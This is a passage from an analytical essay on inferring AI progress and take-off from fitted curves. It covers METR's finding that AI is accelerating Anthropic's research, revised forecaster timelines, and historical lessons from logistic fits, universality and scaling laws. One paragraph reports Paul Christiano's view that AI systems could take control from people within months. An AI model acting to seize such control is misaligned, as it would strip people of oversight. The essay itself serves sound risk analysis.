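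Another year of data may not be enough to choose between them. The 95% interval on the current rate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and an estimate that imprecise could not distinguish a pace of 2.3 from one of 3.0. The difference would be clear by the third year, but by then a self-sustaining loop would already have greatly changed the company's progress.

Evidence from the research process could come sooner. If the loop is strengthening, each new model should help researchers more than the last, and algorithms should improve faster for the same amount of experimental compute. If it is weakening, staff may report ever larger personal gains while algorithmic efficiency grows at a constant rate. The self-reported gain doubled from 6 to 12 times, but this is therefore ambiguous until it is compared with a measure of results. METR had data on both and concluded that AI's contribution was growing, but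 readers cannot see how closely the two moved together.

If experiments are the bottleneck, teams should also have more finished code and more untested ideas waiting for chips. METR saw no evidence of significant limits from algorithms, compute, experiments or data over the next twelve months, but it is not confident in this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information arrived. Outsiders can look at the price of renting chips, which rapid progress should push up because better algorithms let each chip do more valuable work. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought that prices might already be rising, though higher demand from customers would have the same effect.

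Experiments would be better evidence than any of these trends, but they are getting harder to run. METR (2026) found that its randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers were becoming unreliable. The remaining option is to run trials inside AI companies, as Cunningham and colleagues propose.

### How forecasters responded

The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward in November 2026. Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher, a system that can take over AI research, moved from about 2030 to 2027, thezvi reports. All the forecasters in the group now expect such a system in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. METR's assessment influenced the change more than any other factor. If it is right, the group says, AI is speeding up research five months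 ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo had put the probability of such an acceleration at about 4%.

How far to update depends on how often METR's result would appear without a self-sustaining loop. Suppose a forecaster gave a 10% probability to such a loop in 2027, and thought a measurement like METR's had a 40% chance of appearing if the loop was coming and a 4% chance otherwise. The measurement would raise the probability to 53%. But if more spending, catching up or the scale of the index could produce the same measurement in 15% of cases without a loop, the probability would rise only to 23%. The dispute about other causes therefore matters more to the forecast than the exact slope.

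Paul Christiano also expects very rapid progress soon. In a series of talks and an interview after METR published its findings, he said that AI systems could take control from people within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and security are much better. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

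Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had forecast a much smaller speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Before METR's visit, Todd argued that Mythos Preview was roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index, and that AI had helped researchers noticeably but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. The scores of later internal models weaken his claim about the trend, but they have less bearing on his claim about acceleration, which depends on how much a researcher's productivity adds to the company's progress.

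Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers METR's main finding significant despite the wide range, but points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. thezvi agrees with the direction in which forecasts have shifted but thinks they have shifted too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people now expect superintelligence that year when it is only a realistic possibility. In his view, Anthropic and OpenAI had already described most of this acceleration, so METR's confirmation should not have changed anyone's forecast by several years.

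## Does the same curve imply the same mechanism?

METR could not identify the cause of Anthropic's speed-up from the slope of an index, so it examined the company's records. In the 1920s, by contrast, the American biologist Raymond Pearl came to regard the logistic curve as a law of growth that held for yeast, fruit flies and nations. If he was right, a forecaster who finds a logistic curve in AI data can infer the mechanism from it, which is that something is multiplying and using up a limited resource.

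### Pearl's law of growth

Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, fitted a logistic curve to the American censuses from 1790 to 1910. They derived the logistic equation by assuming that a population in a limited area grows at a rate proportional to both its size and the area's unused capacity to support it. Their fitted curve had a ceiling of 197 million people.

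According to Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, Pearl and Reed made the curve pass through three of the census counts. These were the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910. If a, b and c are equally spaced counts, the logistic through them has the ceiling

K = b·[b·(a + c) − 2ac] / (b² − ac).

With counts of 3.929, 23.192 and 91.972 million, K is 197.3 million. If the 1910 count had been 3% higher, K would have been 216 million.

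The curve came within 3.3% of each of the ten other counts, even though one of the assumptions behind it did not hold. The hypothesis assumed a "limited area", but the area of the United States more than tripled between 1790 and 1860 as the country expanded to the Pacific.

Pearl and Reed warned that fitting a curve cannot "in and of itself demonstrate the fundamental law" behind a change (reproduced in Shulman, 1997, *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*). They thought their own formula had a better claim to be such a law because they had derived it from a hypothesis. They also noticed that the same equation describes an autocatalytic reaction, in which a chemical speeds up its own production until the raw material runs out. Over the next twenty years, Pearl and his collaborators applied the curve to almost any living population, including the people of French North Africa,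 and to the growth of cantaloupes.

Pearl, Reed and Kish's *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (1940) compared the forecast with three new censuses and fitted a second curve to all sixteen counts. The table adds later counts from Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*. All figures are in millions.

| Year | Census count | Original logistic | 1940 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 105.7 | 107.4 | 106.1 |
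| 1930 | 122.8 | 122.4 | 120.1 |
| 1940 | 131.4 | 136.3 | 132.8 |
| 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 | 143.8 |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 167.9 | 160.4 |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | 174.3 |
| Ceiling | – | 197.3 | 184.0 |

The forecast for 1930, twenty years after the last count used in the fit, was off by only 0.3%. The 1940 count was lower than expected, so the refit reduced the ceiling to 184 million, although it was already too low. Growth had slowed during the Depression but recovered in the baby boom, and the population passed both ceilings in the 1960s. Texas A&M's logistic, fitted to the counts up to 2000, has a ceiling of 442.5 million, but its value for 1790 is almost twice the actual population.

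Pearl and colleagues could reply that they had always said a population would stay on its curve only if economic, social and natural conditions did not change seriously, and that such a change would call for a new curve. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* describes their idea of successive logistic steps, in which each step begins well before the previous one levels off. This is a reasonable description of history, but almost any rising series can be described this way afterwards. A forecaster needs to know in advance when the next step will begin.

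The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, who invented the curve in the 1830s, met the same difficulty. He wrote that there were infinitely many hypotheses about how growth slows, and he chose the simplest. That hypothesis gave a population ceiling of 6.6 million for Belgium. Two years later he changed the term for the slowdown and got 9.5 million. Belgium's population had passed both ceilings by 2003, when it was 10.2 million.

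### Feller's competition between curves

In 1940 the mathematician William Feller tested whether good logistic fits were evidence for Pearl's law. *An Investigation of the Logistic Model of Population Growth* (Winley, 2011) reports that Feller took S-shaped data from an experiment, picked several other S-shaped functions at random, and ranked them against the logistic by the usual measures of fit, and that the logistic came last. Feller concluded that the logistic's agreement with observed growth added no significant evidence for Pearl's law beyond the plausibility of its derivation.

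*William Feller (2020)*, an online collection of quotations, includes a later textbook passage where Feller makes the point more bluntly. He writes that the normal and Cauchy distributions fit the same data as well or better, and that "the logistic distribution plays no distinguished role whatever". He adds that researchers had fitted logistics to both the height and the weight of plants and animals, although the two cannot follow the same law.

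Suppose an animal keeps its proportions as it grows, so its weight varies with the cube of its height. If height follows a logistic, weight follows the cube of a logistic, which has its inflection point at 42% of the ceiling instead of the logistic's 50%. Height and weight therefore can't both follow a logistic. If a logistic seems to fit both well, the test of fit is too weak to detect the error.

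Pearl's collaborator Charles Winsor knew of the problem. In *The Gompertz curve as a growth curve*, he saw no particular reason to expect the Gompertz curve, another S-curve with three constants, to fit a wider range of data than any other such curve. The cumulative normal curve is the closest alternative to the logistic. With the best choice of scale, the two differ by less than one percentage point everywhere.

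Logistic and cumulative normal curves are so similar that it is hard to tell from an adoption curve why people adopted a new product. Imitation alone produces a logistic curve, while a steadily rising benefit produces a cumulative normal curve if the benefit people require before adopting is normally distributed. A survey could distinguish the two by shape only if it were accurate to a fraction of a percentage point throughout, or covered the earliest stage well, where the proportional difference is much larger. For example, when the cumulative normal curve is at 0.13%, the matching logistic is at about 0.6%.

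Even Pearl's mechanism does not produce an exact logistic curve. Winley models a population in which births and deaths are random, with probabilities that depend on the population's size. The average population grows more slowly than the logistic equation implies, by an amount proportional to the variance in population size. The difference is negligible for a nation but can be noticeable in a small laboratory culture. So a slightly worse fit does not necessarily count against the mechanism, though a good fit is still only weak evidence for it.

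### A logistic for the whole of human history

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) applies the logistic to the complexity of human society, which is much harder to measure than population. He argues that this complexity is now at its peak and will soon decline. He starts with 128 milestones, mostly from lists by the astronomer Carl Sagan, the biochemist Paul Boyer, Modis and a colleague, and ChatGPT. He groups them into 14 clusters, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to AI in 2023.

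Modis assumes that all 14 are equally important. He defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one, which gives

ΔC = I/ΔT,

where ΔC is the added complexity, I the constant importance and ΔT the gap in years. In his units I is about 1, so a milestone followed by a gap of 29 years adds 0.035. The fitted curve is the slope of a logistic, a bell shape, with milestone number on the horizontal axis instead of time. It forecasts the next milestone for 2050–2052 and longer gaps after that.

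The AI milestone has no value yet because nobody knows when the next milestone will come. That leaves 13 points to fit three constants, or ten degrees of freedom. But only about five of those points contain information about a bend, because Modis says that the trend is purely exponential until the Renaissance, the ninth milestone. The fit has an R-squared of 0.985, but the early values are so close to zero that almost any rising curve would match them.

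The more serious problem is that the fitted peak, at milestone 13.75, is beyond the last data point, and the data contain no decline. The forecast decline comes from the symmetry of the bell curve, which Modis assumed before fitting it. His theoretical argument for a rise and fall is that when cream mixes into coffee, the pattern is simple at first, then complicated, then simple again. That makes an eventual peak plausible but gives no reason to put it in the 2020s.

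The forecast record is also weak. Modis's earlier work anticipated AI by 2033, 38 years after the previous milestone, but he now says it came after 28 years. That makes the complexity added by the previous milestone 36% higher than forecast, yet he considers the old and new results largely compatible. If another equally important milestone came in 2030, AI would have added 0.14 units of complexity, four times the forecast. The theory is therefore testable in principle, but only if people agree on what counts as an equally important milestone.

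Modis discusses the objection that recent events seem more important because we remember them better. He replies that the forecasts depend mostly on the last six milestones, a period too short for people to have forgotten major events. This answers the objection about forgetting, but it does not show that the printing press and the Internet were equally important, which the calculation requires.

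### Universality in physics

Physics offers the best argument for inferring a common cause from a common curve. When a fluid such as xenon approaches its critical temperature T_c, the difference in density between liquid and vapour disappears according to

density difference ∝ (T_c − T)^β, with β about 0.33.

In a magnet whose atoms can point only up or down, the magnetisation disappears with the same exponent, although the forces between the atoms are quite different. Physicists call this universality.

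In the early 1970s Kenneth Wilson explained why different materials can share the same exponent, using a method called the renormalisation group. A physicist replaces small blocks of atoms with their averages, works out how the blocks affect each other, rescales the system and repeats the procedure. Near the critical point, the effects of most details of the atoms and their forces shrink at each step. The exponent, β, therefore depends on only a few features, mainly the number of spatial dimensions and the directions in which the atoms can point. Theory gives β = 0.125 for a flat layer of a magnet whose atoms can point only up or down, and about 0.37 for a solid magnet whose atoms can point in any direction.

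The derivation therefore shows which details do not matter and predicts when the exponent should change. Nobody can adjust β for each material to improve the fit, whereas a forecaster fitting a logistic curve chooses a new ceiling, rate and midpoint for every series. Even in physics, the shared exponent shows only that xenon and a magnet have the same dimension and symmetry, not that they have the same forces between their atoms.

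A simple argument explains why exponential and logistic curves are so common. Suppose growth depends smoothly on size, so that dx/dt = f(x), with no growth at x = 0. For small x, one can write

f(x) = r·x − c·x² + d·x³ + …

The first term alone gives an exponential, and the first two together give a logistic with a ceiling of r/c. Many different mechanisms will therefore look exponential at first, and many of them will then bend roughly like a logistic.

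Unlike the microscopic details in physics, however, the neglected terms matter more as the forecast goes on, so early similarity between two curves is very weak evidence that they have similar ceilings. With r = c = 1, the ceiling is 1 when d = 0 and 1.38 when d = 0.2, but the proportional growth rates at x = 0.1 differ by only about 0.2%.

The hyperbolic fits in earlier sections also have different exponents. In the equation dx/dt = k·x^(1+b), b is about 1 for the 1960 population formula, 0.55 for Roodman's fit to world output and 0.15 for the superexponential curve in AI 2027. The fits could still share a mechanism, because b depends on the quantity measured. If y = x², for example, b for y is half of b for x. But anyone who claims a common mechanism needs a theory of how the three measures are related.

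### Patterns that many processes share

Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter raised similar doubts about power laws in *Critical Truths About Power Laws* (2012). A power law, such as the one for β, is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Researchers had reported power laws in subjects ranging from cities to the Internet, often because part of the data looked straight. As a rule of thumb, Stumpf and Porter ask for a straight line over at least a hundredfold range on both axes. They add that even a statistically sound power law is not evidence of universality without a theory of the process behind it.

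Steven Frank's *The common patterns of nature* (2009) explains why unrelated processes often produce the same pattern. When many small influences combine, most information about each one is lost. If they add up and only the average and the spread are preserved, the result is a normal distribution. If only the average is preserved, positive quantities follow an exponential distribution, and if only the average of the logarithm is preserved, they follow a power law. A common pattern is therefore evidence about which information was preserved, but not about the particular influences that were combined.

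Frank's argument about distributions also applies to growth curves. Savageau found that nearly all the well-known cumulative distributions can be written as solutions of one general growth equation. If many unrelated influences determine when each person adopts a product, adoption dates may follow a bell curve, and the running total will then be S-shaped. An S-curve in the number of chatbot users could come from the same kind of averaging as an S-curve in the number of people who have had their first grey hair.

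A fit can still rule out some mechanisms, though it can't show which of the remaining ones produced the curve. A constant doubling time over many years rules out mechanisms that would have produced a clear bend by then, and Young showed that some adoption curves cannot come from contagion.

### Two series that rise together

Forecasters also infer mechanisms from pairs of curves. Training compute and AI capability have both risen for years, so they correlate strongly. But any two series that follow straight lines correlate perfectly, whatever caused them.

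The British statistician Udny Yule examined this problem in *Why do we sometimes get nonsense-correlations between time-series?* (1926). Between 1866 and 1911, the share of English and Welsh marriages that took place in the Church of England had a correlation of 0.95 with the death rate. Both were falling, which produced the correlation even though church weddings did not cause deaths.

Series without a steady trend can mislead in the same way. In *Spurious regressions in econometrics* (1974), Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated pairs of independent random walks. Using a standard test that should have had a 5% error rate, they found a significant relationship about three-quarters of the time. Each shock to a random walk affects all later values, so fifty observations contain far less independent evidence than the test assumes. One remedy is to compare the changes in the two series instead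 of their levels.

Modis's complexity curve has a similar problem. He finds that its peak coincides with the lifetimes of the baby boomers, and that population growth followed a similar bell curve about 25 years earlier. He suggests that a person takes roughly 25 years to grow up and start adding complexity, though he admits this isn't proof. The right choice of delay will line up the peaks of any two single-peaked curves, and it is easy to find a plausible reason for the delay afterwards.

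The evidence that compute improves AI is much stronger because researchers have varied compute deliberately. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes with similar methods and measured their loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Loss fell roughly in proportion to compute^−0.05 over more than seven orders of magnitude of compute. That is a drop by a factor of only about 2.2, which falls far short of Stumpf and Porter's rule on the vertical axis, so the result is convincing mainly because the experiments were controlled.

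Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind later trained over 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They concluded that the largest models of the time were too big for the amount of data they were trained on. To test their prediction that a smaller model trained on more data would do better, they trained Chinchilla, which was a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, on more than four times as much data with about the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher.

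These experiments separate the effect of compute from the effect of time, which a list of model releases cannot do reliably. They also show that total compute only partly explains how good a model is, since the same amount can produce a better or worse one. GPT-5, for example, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scores 12 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Predicting text is also different from doing useful research, so a scaling law for loss does not establish that a take-off will happen.

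### Evidence that can separate mechanisms

Forecasters can often measure the parts of a total. Training compute depends on chip numbers, chip speed and run length, each with its own data and limits, while population depends on births, deaths and migration. *Footprints to singularity* fits world population with a curve based on an exponentially falling death rate, which stays within 10% of the figures from 1700 to 1987. The paper rejects the hyperbola for lacking a physical rationale. That seems too harsh, since Kremer had supplied one, but the paper's own fit does show that falling death rates and more ideas can explain much the same totals. Forecasters need records of births, deaths and inventions to judge how much each contributed.

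Data on parts of a population can also reveal a change that the total hides. *Global population* plots the proportional growth rate against population size and finds two straight stretches that meet around 1970, so no single logistic fits both periods. Separate figures for each country would show whether growth slowed where fertility had fallen, as the usual explanation requires. Griliches made this kind of comparison between regions for hybrid corn. For AI, one could compare progress on tasks that a computer can check with progress on tasks that need human judgement.

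Intervention gives stronger evidence, where it is possible. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgii Gause grew the single-celled animal *Paramecium* with two concentrations of food, and found that halving the food roughly halved the maximum population. This supports the view that food limited the population in his tubes. Fitting a logistic curve to one tube could not have established that. Cunningham and colleagues propose trials inside AI companies that would be a comparable test of the feedback behind a take-off.

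A mechanism can also predict one measurement from another. Ord's hypothesis of a constant risk of failure is compatible with exponential growth in the time horizon, but it predicts a much longer 80% horizon, relative to the 50% horizon, than METR's data show. Researchers could test the price model of adoption in a similar way by measuring the elasticity of substitution and the fall in prices independently of the adoption curve. If adoption grew at half the rate those two figures imply, falling prices could not be affecting adoption as the model assumes.

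The seven cases differ greatly in how much evidence of this kind is available.

| Case | Curve | Rival mechanisms | Independent evidence | Forecast record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Exponential | More spending, cheaper computing, longer runs | Strong: separate data on chips, costs and run length | The 2018 fit was about 50,000 times too high by 2025; the 2022 large-scale fit was 35 times too low |
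| Capability indices | Straight line that steepens in 2024 | Reasoning training, other training changes, distorted scale | Moderate: gains were largest where reasoning should help, but the measures overlap | A straight-line forecast from September 2024 was slightly too low after a year |
| METR's time horizons | Exponential, superexponential or sigmoid | Fewer errors, better error correction, the use of human time as a scale | Weak: few direct measurements of errors, and slower growth on OpenAI's internal tasks | Later models passed the single sigmoid's ceiling within months; doubling times have shortened |
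| Adoption of AI | Logistic | Imitation, different thresholds, falling prices, product changes | Good for hybrid corn, weak for chatbots | The fitted ceiling for ChatGPT fell from almost 2 billion to 1.46 billion in a year |
| Population and world output | Hyperbola or a series of steps | More people and ideas, falling death rates, one-off industrialisation | Moderate: isolated regions and fertility records | Population growth has fallen since 1968; output has grown more slowly than Roodman's curve |
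| AI 2027 | Superexponential | Easier progress at long horizons, AI speeding up research | Weak: uncertain estimates of research returns and compute bottlenecks | Corrections moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029; both curves were too low for April 2026 |
| Anthropic's capability index | Straight line that steepens in October 2025 | AI assistance, more spending, catching up, distorted scale | Potentially strong, but Anthropic removed much of it from the public report | Too recent to judge |
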